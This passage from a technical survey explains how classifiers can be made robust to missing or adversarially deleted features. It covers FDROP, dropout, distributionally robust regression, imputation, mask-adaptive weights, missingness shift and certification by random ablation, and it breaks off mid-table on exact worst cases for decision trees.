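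Blanchet and colleagues show that dropout is also a worst-case method, but against a weaker adversary. This adversary multiplies each feature by an independent random number that lies between 0 and 1/(1 - q) and averages 1. If the loss is convex, moving a multiplier towards the ends of its range without changing its average never lowers the expected loss. The worst multiplier therefore takes only the values 0 and 1/(1 - q), and it must be 0 with probability q to average 1. This is the noise that dropout uses, so the average loss under dropout is an upper bound on the average loss under any other noise the adversary could choose, such as noise from sensors that lose part of their signal.

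This adversary must fix the noise distribution without seeing the example and treat each feature separately, whereas FDROP's adversary sees the example and chooses jointly which features to remove. The dispute is therefore largely about how much feature removal can depend on the input.

Blanchet and colleagues also suggest setting the deletion probability to c/√n for n training examples, with c chosen so that the dropout loss on the training data exceeds the true loss on complete data with, say, 95% probability. This rule is meant to control overfitting, and the deletion probability shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The rule isn't suitable for matching q to a sensor's failure rate, which doesn't fall with more training data.

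### An experiment that would settle it

Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 2% on complete inputs and 50% during an outage, and another has rates of 4% and 10%. The second makes fewer errors overall if the outage affects more than about 4.8% of inputs. A designer with good records of past outages can do this calculation and should probably minimise the average loss. Without such records, the designer can only guess the average loss, but the worst-case bound holds however often the outage occurs.

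A fair test would train FDROP and Dropout-SVM on the same complete data, with K and q fixed before examining any incomplete inputs. It would then measure errors under random deletion, worst-case deletion, and masks replayed from a deployed system's logs. The results on replayed masks would be the informative ones, because random masks favour Dropout-SVM and worst-case masks favour FDROP.

A published comparison of this kind is hard to find. Dekel and Shamir deleted the most useful features from their test examples, but they didn't compare their methods with training on random deletions. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* comes closest. It uses several real datasets where people hide features to get a better decision, and compares its classifiers with methods that handle missing data but ignore the incentive to hide it. One of its classifiers is a logistic regression with only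 non-negative features and weights, so hiding a feature can never raise the score. The paper reports that its methods did well overall, which is some evidence that ignoring how features come to be missing hurts performance. But the classifier could see which features were missing, and people hid them only to gain acceptance, so we can conclude little from it about FDROP and silent deletion.

### When some features are more likely to shift

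Distributionally robust training falls between preparing for the worst deletion and preparing for the average one. It minimises the average loss under the worst distribution of inputs near the observed one. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, add that some features are more likely to shift than others.

In their method, the adversary pays for every change to a training example, and the average payment per example can't exceed a limit ε. Changing a label is infinitely expensive, so labels stay fixed. The designer supplies a probability ρ for each feature. For a categorical feature with k possible values, ρ is the probability that the value stays the same in deployment, and changing it costs

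ln(ρ·(k - 1)/(1 - ρ)).

For a numerical feature, ρ is the probability that the value moves by at most u, and each unit of change adds -ln(1 - ρ)/u to the total. The limit on the total is ε = -ln θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller θ gives more protection.

Changing a yes/no feature has a weight of about 4.60 if the feature stays the same 99% of the time, and 1.39 if it stays the same 80% of the time. With θ = 0.5, the average weight per example is limited to 0.69, so the adversary can change the less reliable feature in half of the examples, or the more reliable one in 15%. With θ = 0.9, these shares fall to 7.6% and 2.3%. The designer expects the less reliable feature to change in 20% of cases, and the set allows that many changes only if θ is about 0.76 or lower. A θ of 0.9 therefore excludes the changes the designer expects, and doesn't mean that the set covers 90% of what may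 happen.

If all the features are numerical, the training problem reduces to minimising

average log loss + ε · (largest value of |w_j| divided by the cost per unit for feature j).

This is a version of the L∞ penalty in which reliable features can have larger weights. If two features have the same u, one with ρ = 0.9 can have a weight about 2.5 times that of one with ρ = 0.6 for the same penalty. Categorical features make the problem harder because the number of constraints grows exponentially. Sun and colleagues replace these constraints with a longest-path problem on a graph that adds one feature at a time and tracks the total cost so far. Their program ran up to 408 times faster on average than an earlier method.

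They tested the classifiers on 13 public datasets, with 5,000 randomly perturbed versions of the test data for each setting. Compared with a distributionally robust method that gives every feature the same cost, their method reduced average calibration error by up to 36% and raised average AUROC by up to 18%. On the worst of the 5,000 versions, it reduced calibration error by up to 42% and raised AUROC by up to 48%. A very small ε gave little protection, and a very large one made predictions worse.

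These figures are the best cases. In the main tests, the perturbations also followed the probabilities that the designer had supplied, which the competing methods didn't have. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested wrong probabilities, for example by making every feature 0.2 less reliable than the designer had assumed, and report that their method still performed well. Rough estimates of reliability, such as those based on expert judgement, may be good enough.

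The experiments shifted values but didn't delete features, and the distance used doesn't fit deletion very well. Setting a numerical feature to zero counts as a larger change when its value is large, although a sensor is no less likely to fail at high readings. The calibration also treats features as independent. If a feed carries five yes/no features, each with ρ = 0.95, changing all five adds up to a distance of 14.7, while a single event with the same 5% probability would have a distance of only 2.9. To cover a feed outage at its real frequency, the designer would need a distance that counts the loss of the whole feed as one change.

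## Classifiers that know which features are absent

FDROP, Dekel and Shamir's linear program, and dropout training each produce a single set of weights that is used for every mask. If the data pipeline passes the mask to the classifier, the classifier can use different weights for different masks.

Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, and the correct label is +1 when that reading is above 0.75. A classifier with a weight of 0.5 on each sensor and a threshold of 0.75 makes no mistakes on complete inputs. At a reading of 1, the score is 1. If one sensor fails and silently reads zero, the score drops to 0.5 and the prediction flips. A classifier given the identity of the failed sensor can double the weight on the other, which brings the score back to 1.

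Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because two inputs with different correct labels can get the same score. One working sensor that reads 1 gives a score of 0.5, and so do two working sensors that both read 0.5.

To put this generally, let L_m(f) be the average loss of rule f on inputs with mask m. Then

average over m of (lowest L_m(f) for that mask) ≤ lowest value, over f, of (average over m of L_m(f)).

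The best single rule is also a candidate for each mask, so choosing a rule separately for each mask can't raise the loss. This is true of both the average and the maximum loss over masks. Knowing which features are absent therefore can't hurt a designer who can find the best rule for every mask. Finding those rules is difficult because twenty features have 2^20 = 1,048,576 masks, and a rule learned from a handful of examples may be worse than one fixed rule learned from all of them. A budget of at most three absent features makes this easier by reducing the number of masks to 1,351.

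### One model per mask, or imputation

The direct approach is to split the training data by mask and train a separate model, called a pattern submodel, on each part. If 20 features are each independently missing half the time, a training set of 10,000 examples has fewer than 0.01 examples per mask on average, so nearly all masks are absent from it.

A complete training set doesn't have this shortage, because the designer can delete the same features from every example and train each submodel on the full sample. For least-squares regression, the submodels don't need to be stored. The software can compute the weights for any mask when it arrives, using the averages and pairwise products of the remaining features and the outcome. This approach assumes that incomplete inputs in use resemble complete training examples with some features deleted.

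Imputation fills in missing features with estimates and then applies an ordinary model. In the two-sensor example, copying the working sensor's reading has the same effect as doubling its weight. For a linear score, filling in each missing feature's average value given the observed features produces the correct average score, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For a nonlinear model, filling in averages can give the wrong output. If the model's output is x² and a missing x is equally likely to be 1 or -1, filling in the average gives 0, but the output is 1 for either value. Multiple imputation instead draws several plausible values and averages the resulting predictions.

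Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, find that, with unlimited data, the imputed value should be as conspicuous as possible, so an accurate estimate isn't always the best choice. An age of -999, for example, marks the age as missing, and a decision tree can learn a separate rule for it. By contrast, statisticians estimating a model's parameters want imputed values close to the true ones. Conspicuous values also require training data with gaps. A model trained only on complete records can't learn how to treat an age of -999, and a linear one would multiply it by the weight for age.

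### Weights that depend on the mask

Between one rule and a million there are intermediate options. Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2024), in *Adaptive Optimization for Prediction with Missing Data*, study linear models whose weights are functions of the mask. The score is the sum of w_j(m)·x_j over the observed features, and the models differ in how freely w_j(m) can vary:

| Model | Effect of the mask | Coefficients for d features | With d = 20 |
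|---|---|---|---|
| Static | None | d | 20 |
| Static with affine intercept | Each absent feature adds a constant to the score | 2d + 1 | 41 |
| Affine | Each absent feature adds a correction to every remaining weight | d + d² | 420 |
| Finitely adaptive | Each of Q groups of masks has its own weights | d·Q | 20·Q |
| Fully adaptive | Each mask has its own weights | d·2^d | 20,971,520 |

In the affine model,

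w_j(m) = w_0j + sum over k of W_jk·m_k,

where w_0j is the weight on complete inputs and W_jk is the correction to it when feature k is absent. For the two sensors, corrections of 0.5 double the remaining weight as required. With three identical sensors the affine model is no longer enough. The weights start at 1/3 and should rise to 1/2 when one sensor fails, so each correction is 1/6. When two fail, the last sensor's weight rises to 2/3, but it should be 1. A reading of 1 then scores 0.67, below the threshold of 0.75. Fixing this takes a term for the two failures occurring together, and the number of such terms grows quickly with the number of features.

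The affine intercept is a form of imputation. Adding b_j to the score when feature j is absent has the same effect as filling in b_j/w_j, as long as w_j isn't zero. Unlike in mean imputation, the model learns the filled-in value and the weights together. Suppose the outcome is proportional to a single feature, whose recorded values average 5 and whose missing values average 12. Mean imputation fills in 5, but the joint fit learns 12 because it also uses the outcomes of the examples where the feature is missing.

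The finitely adaptive model groups masks with a decision tree. It starts with all masks in one group and splits them by whether a particular feature is missing, choosing the feature whose split reduces the training error most. It then repeats this within each group until there are too few examples or the gain is too small.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested these models on artificial data with 10% to 80% of the values missing. They removed values either at random or because the values were extreme, which they call censoring. The figures below are average out-of-sample R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain on new data.

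| Method | Random gaps, linear outcome | Random gaps, neural-network outcome | Censored, linear outcome | Censored, neural-network outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adaptive linear model | 0.558 | 0.354 | 0.641 | 0.524 |
| Imputed constants learned jointly with the predictor | 0.537 | 0.389 | 0.631 | 0.514 |
| Mean imputation, then prediction | 0.533 | 0.397 | 0.562 | 0.469 |
| Imputation from the other features (mice), then prediction | 0.556 | 0.424 | 0.457 | 0.340 |

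The most elaborate imputation method does well when values are missing at random and worst when they are censored. Censored values are missing because they were extreme, and elaborate imputation loses this information by filling in ordinary values. The adaptive models can use the fact that a value is missing, so they score higher on censored data than on data with values missing at random.

Adaptive models had less of an advantage on real data. On features from 63 public datasets with missing values, the affine model and the static model with an affine intercept did about equally well, and the finitely adaptive model was often the worst of the adaptive models. In the 46 datasets with a real outcome, mean imputation tied for first with the jointly learned constants. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that values in real datasets may be closer to missing at random than those in their adversarial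 test cases. Using only the features that were never missing performed much worse than any of these methods.

In all these experiments, the training data also had missing values. A designer with complete training data would have to delete some values, and a model can't learn from random deletions that extreme values are the ones that go missing.

### Models that avoid asking for missing values

A model can also be built so that it rarely needs the absent features. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues, 2025) compares two decision trees for diagnosing cognitive impairment. The ordinary tree first splits on hippocampal volume, measured by an MRI scan that 77% of the patients never had. The other tree first splits on the score from a short cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients with low scores, all of whom had one, so it never needs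 a missing value. Its AUROC is 0.73, against 0.74 for the ordinary tree.

They measure this with missingness reliance, ρ, the share of inputs for which the model uses at least one missing feature. Training minimises

average loss + α·ρ,

where a larger α puts more weight on avoiding missing values. For a tree, the penalty applies at each split and counts the examples at that node whose splitting feature is missing. A linear model can't ask for a feature only in some cases, so the penalty falls on the feature as a whole. Each absolute weight has a penalty of λ + α times the share of examples in which that feature is missing, and features that are often absent tend to drop out. In boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, an example adds no further penalty for a missing feature that an earlier tree has already used.

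Stempfle and colleagues tested the approach on six datasets. The table gives AUROC and reliance for four of them, both in percent. The value before each arrow is for the ordinary model, and the value after it is for the missingness-avoiding version.

| Dataset and task | Linear: AUROC | Linear: reliance | Random forest: AUROC | Random forest: reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, change in dementia diagnosis | 72.0 → 68.4 | 64.1 → 11.8 | 75.0 → 78.0 | 66.1 → 3.2 |
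| FICO, credit risk | 79.1 → 75.8 | 75.4 → 5.7 | 77.3 → 76.3 | 65.4 → 5.8 |
| LIFE, national life expectancy | 98.7 → 97.7 | 63.4 → 21.0 | 97.8 → 97.2 | 82.8 → 24.2 |
| NHANES, hypertension | 85.1 → 84.5 | 100 → 0.4 | 81.6 → 84.0 | 100 → 0.2 |

The reductions in reliance are large, and the losses in AUROC are mostly small. The losses are small partly because the selection procedure picked the model with the lowest reliance among those within 5% of the best validation AUROC. The NHANES result arises because the survey measured blood pressure with different equipment in different years, so almost everybody lacks some version of the measurement, but the versions can substitute for one another. Reliance fell much less for single decision trees, by 4.4 percentage points on average, because they already use few features.

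Low reliance on missing values can conflict with robustness. Suppose four features are each missing 10% of the time, independently. A classifier that spreads its weight over all four relies on a missing value in 34% of cases, while one that uses only the first feature does so in 10%. The second classifier is better by this measure, but it has no information when its one feature is missing, whereas the first classifier's predictions change little when it loses a single feature. The measure suits a doctor who wants to know that every number behind a prediction was actually observed, but it is less useful for someone who wants predictions to stay accurate when a feature is missing.

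The method also depends on patterns in which values are missing. If features disappear independently and at random, Stempfle and colleagues prove that, however the splits are arranged, reliance is at least the share of inputs for which the model uses a feature, multiplied by how often that feature is missing. On complete training data the penalty is zero for every model, so the method reduces to ordinary training. And if a clinic no longer scans every patient with a low test score, the tree that never needed a missing value will start to need scans that were not taken.

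### When the pattern of absence changes

The clinic's new scanning policy is a missingness shift. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a real record system in which such a shift would be easy to cause. Only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a vaccination on record, although public-health data for the region put the true rate between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people got the vaccine at a pharmacy, and the hospital had no record of it. If the hospital added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in the patients.

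The record system can't distinguish "not vaccinated" from "not recorded", so this is silent deletion. Zhou and colleagues show how badly an unadjusted model can then do. In one of their constructions, the training data are complete and the first of two features is always missing in use:

- X1 is random with mean 0 and variance 1.
- X2 = a·X1 + noise.
- Y = b·X1 + c·X2 + noise, and both noise terms have variance 1.

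The best predictor on complete data has weight b on X1 and c on X2. If b = 10, c = 1 and a = -10, the effects of X1 on Y cancel, so Y is the sum of two noise terms and has a variance of 2. But X2 is mostly -10·X1, which the predictor's 10·X1 term normally removes. When X1 is replaced by zero with nothing marking it as missing, the prediction is just X2. Its error is 10·X1 plus noise, with an average squared error of 101, compared with 2 for always predicting the mean. Raising b, and changing a to match, can make the ratio between these two errors arbitrarily large.

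FDROP can't fail this badly on its training data if no more than K features disappear. Setting all the weights to zero gives a hinge loss of 1 on every example and no L2 penalty, so FDROP's trained weights have an average worst-case hinge loss of at most 1, a limit that ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

Missingness shift is much easier to handle when the model sees the mask. Zhou and colleagues prove that if features disappear at random, or for reasons that depend only on features that are always recorded, missingness shift reduces to covariate shift. Some inputs become more or less common, but the probability of each label given the observed features and the mask stays the same, so the best predictor does too. A learner can still go wrong if its model is too simple to represent that predictor, or if the training data lack the masks that appear at deployment.

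Without the mask, some repair is possible using unlabelled data from the new setting. The true rate of missingness is generally unknowable, because a feature that is nonzero in 25% of records could be complete, or it could be nonzero in 50% of cases with half of those lost. But the ratio between two settings is observable. If a feature is nonzero in 40% of the old records and 30% of the new ones, deleting a further quarter of the old nonzero values makes the old records match. This works when every feature is missing at least as often in the new setting, and for linear models a formula also handles the other direction. (The formula in the paper has r, the relative missingness rate, where it needs 1 - r. As printed, it would give zero weights when nothing has shifted.)

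In tests on artificial data with two identical features, the unadjusted linear predictor had 1.26 times the error of predicting the mean, and the adjustment reduced this to 0.19 times. XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, needed no adjustment, since a tree can use whichever copy isn't zero. On intensive-care data, the adjustments made predictions worse. A linear model trained at one hospital predicted deaths at another with an AUROC of 0.593 unadjusted, and 0.540 and 0.555 with the two adjustments. Zhou and colleagues point out that the hospitals probably differ in more than their record-keeping, and that doctors don't omit tests at random.

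*Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues, 2024) extends the result for known masks. It studies the Bayes predictor, which is the average outcome given the observed features and the mask, and the best possible prediction under squared error. This predictor averages the complete-data prediction over the plausible values of the missing features. If missingness depends only on observed values, the mask adds no information about the missing values, so the average doesn't depend on how often or why features are missing. The Bayes predictor therefore stays the same under any shift between two such mechanisms. It may change if missingness depends on unobserved values before or after the shift.

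This also determines when a designer with complete training data can create submodels by deleting features. The submodels target the right predictor if whether a feature is missing at deployment depends only on the recorded values. If it also depends on the outcome, as when severely ill patients are more likely to get an MRI, the submodels can miss important information, because a feature's absence then helps predict the outcome and complete training data cannot show how.

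The theorem is about ideal predictors, and learned ones were less stable. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained several methods on 100,000 artificial examples with 50 features and half of the values missing, then tested them with a quarter missing. The Bayes predictor held up, consistent with the theorem, and lost little even when absence depended on the missing values. Of the learned methods, their own neural network, NeuMISE, came closest to it. NeuMISE leaves observed features unchanged and fills in only the missing ones. A method that combined imputation with the mask did particularly badly when absence depended on the missing values and the features were weakly correlated. A shift in the other direction helped two imputation methods. When tested with half of the values missing, they did better if they had trained with a quarter missing than with half, perhaps because they had more data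 for learning how to impute.

### Training for patterns nobody has seen

The adjustments by Zhou and colleagues need records from the new setting. Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, assume that none are available and instead delete extra features during training. Their neural network receives a learned marker for each missing feature, so its predictions can depend on which features are absent. The training loss has one term for errors on the original examples and another for errors on copies with 20% of the features deleted at random. A third term penalises a different prediction on the damaged copy when the network's confidence in its prediction for the original is at least 95%.

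They compared it with eight other methods on ten public datasets of tabular data. These are some of the average AUROC figures, in percent, when absence depended only on observed values:

| Method | Complete training, complete test | Complete training, 30% missing in test | 15% missing in training, 30% in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 91.17 | 75.33 | 86.29 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 89.84 | 83.96 | 84.32 |
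| Random forest | 88.19 | 81.59 | 82.94 |
| MIRRAMS | 91.88 | 87.58 | 87.50 |

XGBoost loses almost 16 points when it is trained on complete data and tested on data with missing values. It sends missing values down a default branch at each split, and it can't learn which branch to choose from complete data. Training with 15% of the values missing recovers 11 of those points. MIRRAMS is still ahead, but the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the new loss and how much from training on more missing values, since the other methods didn't get the extra deletions. Training XGBoost on copies of the data with values randomly deleted would be a simple way to find out. The paper also describes MIRRAMS as consistently better than the other methods, but XGBoost leads by 90.31 to 90.14 when 15% of the training values are missing and the test data are complete.

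Lee and colleagues argue that random deletion covers every pattern that may occur in use. But independent deletion, like dropout, rarely removes a whole feed. All five of its features disappear together in only about one in 3,000 damaged copies. The test patterns also came from artificial deletion, so the results provide little evidence about performance when a whole feed fails.

### Features that are absent throughout deployment

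In some deployments the mask never varies. For example, a hospital abroad may not collect a measurement that the model's developers had for every patient. Training a model without that measurement is the right solution as long as the missing values relate to the observed ones as they did in training. Minimax methods, which minimise the worst case over a set of possibilities, are designed for deployments where that relationship has changed.

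*Robust Prediction when Features are Missing* (Liu, Zachariah and Stoica, 2020) presents a method that guards against missing features with outlying values. Its reference point is an oracle, an ideal predictor that observes the missing features. Methods of this kind limit the error when a missing value is unusual, but accept a larger error on typical cases. For example, suppose the outcome equals a missing feature z with variance 1, and the only observed feature is x = z plus noise, also with variance 1. The best predictor on average is 0.5·x, with a mean squared error of 0.5. If z is 10, this predictor's average guess is 5 and its mean squared error is about 25. Predicting x itself doubles the ordinary error to 1, but the error stays at 1 however extreme z is.

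In *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider a change in the whole distribution of the missing features. They wanted to predict which patients recover well neurologically after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Their training data covered 9,755 American patients and included ambulance response time, epinephrine dose and blood pH. Registries in Singapore, Japan and Korea record none of these three features. Good outcomes were also much rarer there, at 3.1% to 4.2%, compared with 19.3% in the American data.

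Their method, DRUM, assumes that the probability of a good outcome, given all the features, is the same everywhere. What may change is how the missing features A are distributed among patients with the same observed features X. The uncertainty set contains every such distribution within a chosen distance δ of the American one. DRUM then looks for the prediction m(X) that maximises the smallest value, over this set, of

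average of Y² - (Y - m(X))²,

which is the improvement in squared error over always predicting zero. For any fixed distribution of A, the best m(X) is the average outcome given X, and the improvement equals the average of m(X)². The adversary therefore picks the allowed distribution that pushes the predictions closest to zero.

Suppose that, among patients who look alike on the recorded features, 30% recover well after a low epinephrine dose and 10% after a high dose. Half of the American patients received a high dose, so a model that doesn't use the dose predicts 20%. If the set allows the share with a high dose to range from 20% to 80%, DRUM assumes 80% and predicts 14%.

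At all three Asian sites, DRUM reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, by at least 45% compared with the best alternative, without using any outcomes from those sites in training. The result is encouraging, but the choice of zero as the baseline probably helped, because it makes DRUM lower the predicted chance of a good outcome, and good outcomes happened to be rarer in Asia. If the researchers had coded a poor outcome as 1 instead, the same adversary would have pushed the predicted risk of a poor outcome towards zero, and so raised the predicted chance of a good one, even with the same data and uncertainty set. In the example, it would assume that only 20% received a high dose and predict a poor outcome for 74%, which implies that 26% recover well.

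DRUM's guarantee covers the average improvement over predicting zero. It doesn't limit the error for any one patient or the squared error itself, because a different distribution of A also changes the average of Y². The guarantee holds only if the true distribution lies within δ of the American one and the outcome depends on the full set of features in the same way at every site. A hospital that doesn't record epinephrine doses can't check either condition.

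## Guarantees for single predictions and nonlinear models

DRUM's guarantee applies to an average over many patients. If we know which features are missing and a range for each missing value, we can sometimes guarantee an individual prediction. For example, a patient's resting heart rate is almost certainly between 30 and 220 beats per minute even if nobody has measured it.

### The range of possible scores

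With a linear classifier, the lowest possible score puts each missing feature at whichever end of its range hurts the score most:

lowest score = b + (sum of w_j·x_j over the observed features) + (sum of min(w_j·l_j, w_j·u_j) over the missing features),

where b is the bias and l_j and u_j are the ends of feature j's range. The highest score has max in place of min. If the lowest score is above zero, the prediction is certainly positive. If the highest is below zero, it is certainly negative. Otherwise it is undetermined, and the system could flag it for review.

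Suppose that every feature lies between -1 and 1, the first feature is missing and the other three equal 1. For the concentrated classifier from earlier, with weights (3, 0.2, 0.2, -0.4), the observed features contribute 0 to the score. The score could be anywhere from -3 to 3, so the prediction is undetermined. The observed features contribute 2.1 to the spread classifier's score, so that score lies between 1.4 and 2.8 and the prediction is certainly positive. The prediction could still be wrong, because the interval only shows that the missing value can't change it.

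The width of the interval is the sum of |w_j|·(u_j - l_j) over the missing features. If staff have time to collect only one missing value, choosing the feature with the largest term narrows the interval most.

The interval also helps when software fills in missing features with zeros. If every missing feature's range includes zero, the interval contains both the zero-filled score and the score on the true values. If the whole interval is also on one side of zero, the two scores have the same sign, so filling in zeros hasn't changed the prediction.

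These guarantees hold only if the missing values lie within their assumed ranges, so a range taken from the training data fails for a patient whose value falls outside it. Separate ranges also ignore relationships between features, and may allow a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic one. The interval is then valid but too wide, so some predictions look undetermined even though no possible missing values would change them. If the relationships are linear inequalities, solving two small linear programs gives the exact ends of the interval.

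### Certain predictions and the value of another test

Database researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, namely which answers to a query stay the same however the blanks in a table are filled in. Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to machine learning in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*. In their setting, the training data has blanks, such as a missing age in one row, but the input to classify is complete. They call a prediction certain if the classifiers trained on all possible completions of the table agree on it.

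If the table has N rows and each has up to M possible versions, there can be M^N completions. For a general classifier, the only way to check a prediction is to train on every completion. Checking is much faster for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which take a majority vote among the few training examples most similar to the input. Karlaš and colleagues show that, with two classes, checking a prediction takes time proportional to N·M.

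One extreme completion is enough to test a label. In it, every row with that label takes the version least similar to the input, and every other row takes its most similar version. If the label still wins the vote, it wins in every completion. A table of 1,000 rows with five versions each has 5^1000 completions, but this check needs only 5,000 comparisons. The interval for a linear score is also found by setting every unknown to its worst value.

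Karlaš and colleagues use whether predictions are certain to decide how much data to clean. Once every prediction on a validation set is certain, cleaning more rows can't change any of them, because the true table is one of the completions already considered. They also count how many completions produce each label. This gives more detail than the three outcomes for a linear score, where the intervals from -0.01 to 6 and from -3 to 3 are both undetermined.

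For inputs with missing values at deployment, Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Missing Value Uncertainty*, estimate a probability. What they call hard confidence is the probability that a prediction would stay the same if somebody collected all the missing values. Ordinary confidence is the probability that the prediction is correct, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose that two patients each have a 70% chance of having a disease, and each has missed one test:

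- The first patient's test would move the chance to either 60% or 80%. The prediction is "disease" both ways, so hard confidence is 100%.
- The second patient's test is decisive and would move the chance to either 0 or 100%. Hard confidence is 70%.

If only the predicted class matters, the second patient's test may be worth ordering and the first patient's isn't.

One method first trains an ordinary classifier on complete data. A second network then takes partly hidden inputs and learns to predict the distribution of outputs that the classifier would give on the complete inputs. On photographs of faces with the top or bottom half hidden, the method's estimates were about as well calibrated as those obtained by filling in the hidden half many times with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), and it was at least 100 times faster.

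Hard confidence is an estimate with no guarantee. Like submodels trained by deleting features from complete data, the second network can make serious errors if whether a value is missing depends on something unrecorded. The face experiment was also a fairly easy test of the method, because training and testing used the same half-image masks.

### Why sorting fails for nonlinear models

FDROP's rule of deleting the K largest contributions works because a linear score is a sum with one term per feature. In a nonlinear model, the effect of losing a feature can depend on which other features are present.

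A classifier whose score is max(x1, x2) gives a score of 1 to a positive example with both features equal to 1. Deleting either feature leaves the score at 1 because the other still provides the maximum, but deleting both lowers it to 0. Neither feature would therefore appear to matter in a search that deletes one at a time.

Single deletions can also overstate the effect of deleting several features together. On the same example, a score of 1 - |x1 - x2| falls from 1 to 0 when either feature is missing, but stays at 1 when both are. Adding the separate effects would predict a score of -1.

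Greedy search deletes the most damaging feature, then the most damaging of those that remain, and so on. It can also fail. Suppose the score is max(x1, x2) + 0.1·x3 + 0.1·x4, all four features equal 1 and K = 2. Greedy search deletes x3 and x4, because deleting x1 or x2 alone doesn't change the score. This leaves a margin of 1.0 and a hinge loss of 0, whereas deleting x1 and x2 leaves a margin of 0.2 and a hinge loss of 0.8.

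### Lower bounds, upper bounds and counting masks

Searching for damaging masks gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The true worst mask is at least as bad as the worst one found, but it may be much worse, and a search that finds no problem proves nothing. A certificate gives an upper bound, because it proves that no allowed mask can cause a larger loss. Trying every mask gives the exact answer, which is practical only if there are few of them:

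| Inputs | Masks | Time per example at 1,000 evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, any of which may be absent | 64 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 features, up to 3 absent | 1,351 | 1.4 seconds |
| 100 features, up to 5 absent | 79,375,496 | 22 hours |

An exhaustive check also needs the complete input, so developers can run it on test data before deployment but not on an input that has already lost features.

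### Certificates from random ablation

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) obtain a certificate by classifying each input by vote. For each vote, they keep k of the d features, chosen at random, hide the rest, and have a base classifier label the input from those k features. The final prediction is the label with the most votes.

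Suppose that ρ features are missing or wrong. A random subset that contains none of them looks exactly as it did before, so its vote can't change. The share of subsets that contain at least one of them is

Δ = 1 - C(d - ρ, k)/C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the worst case, all of these votes had gone to the winning label and now go elsewhere, so the winner's share falls by at most Δ. With two classes, the prediction can't change if the winning share is above 0.5 + Δ.

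For 20 features and votes based on three features each, there are 1,140 subsets. If two features are affected, 816 subsets avoid both. Δ is therefore 324/1,140, or about 0.284, and a share above about 0.784 is certified. The choice of k matters a great deal:

| Features per vote, out of 20 | Share needed to cover 2 affected features | Most affected features a unanimous vote can cover |
|---|---|---|
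| 1 | 0.60 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.947 | 2 |

If each vote uses ten features, even unanimous votes can't certify the prediction against the loss of one feature. Using fewer features per vote gives stronger certificates but makes each vote less accurate.

The proof makes no assumption about the new values of the affected features, so it covers corruption as well as deletion. It also applies to inputs that are already incomplete. If an input has lost two features and its winning share is above 0.784, the complete input would have received the same prediction. Checking this requires neither ranges for the missing values nor a record of which features are missing.

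When the two missing features are known, the requirement is weaker because the system can count only the 816 votes that don't use them. If more than 570 of these (about 70%) agree on a label, that label has a majority of all 1,140 votes whatever the missing values are.

### What the voting costs

With 20 features, a computer can go through all 1,140 subsets. Images have far too many subsets for this, so Levine and Feizi sample them. They use 1,000 random subsets to identify the likely winner and another 10,000 to put a lower limit on its share, which makes the certificate valid with 95% confidence. Running the base classifier thousands of times for one prediction takes a lot of computation when the classifier is a large network.

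The voting classifiers were also less accurate than ordinary networks on undamaged images:

| Dataset | Pixels kept per vote | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy of the vote | Changed pixels certified, median image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs in 1,000 classes | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

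The loss of 2.4 points on MNIST may be acceptable, but about 15 points on the other two datasets is a large loss for a small guarantee. Sixteen pixels are 0.03% of an ImageNet image, so the certificate covers a few dead pixels but not a blocked corner of the lens.

The certificate probably understates the classifier's robustness. When Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST classifier by searching for damaging changes, they had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed. The smallest number of changed pixels that would fool the classifier on a typical image is therefore likely between 8 and 31.

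Levine and Feizi's method is strong partly because it encodes hidden pixels differently from every real colour, so the base classifier can detect which pixels are hidden. A similar method developed at the same time replaced hidden pixels with random values without marking them. That method's median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour channel of one pixel on ImageNet.

Random ablation can also handle features that fail in groups, by treating each group as one feature. With six groups and two groups per vote, there are 15 votes, and losing any one group affects five of them. If at least 13 votes agree, at least eight of those are unaffected by the loss, which is still a majority. This certificate takes only 15 evaluations, but each vote has to be reasonably accurate with a third of the groups.

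### Exact answers for trees

For a single decision tree, it is possible to find the exact worst case without trying every mask. A tree has a limited number of leaves, and each leaf has a list of conditions that an input must meet to reach it. For every leaf, check each feature in its conditions:

1. If the feature's actual value meets the conditions, keep the feature.
2. If it doesn't but zero does, the adversary must delete the feature.
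3. If neither does, no mask leads to this leaf.

The adversary can reach a leaf if it needs at most K deletions. The worst case is the reachable leaf with the lowest margin.

For example, suppose a tree first tests whether x1 is above 0.5. If it is, the tree predicts +1 when x2 is above 0.5 and -1 otherwise. If it isn't, the tree predicts -1 when x3 is above 0.5 and +1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 0) with label +1, the four leaves are:

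| Leaf | Prediction | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|
| x1 high, x2 high | +1 | None |
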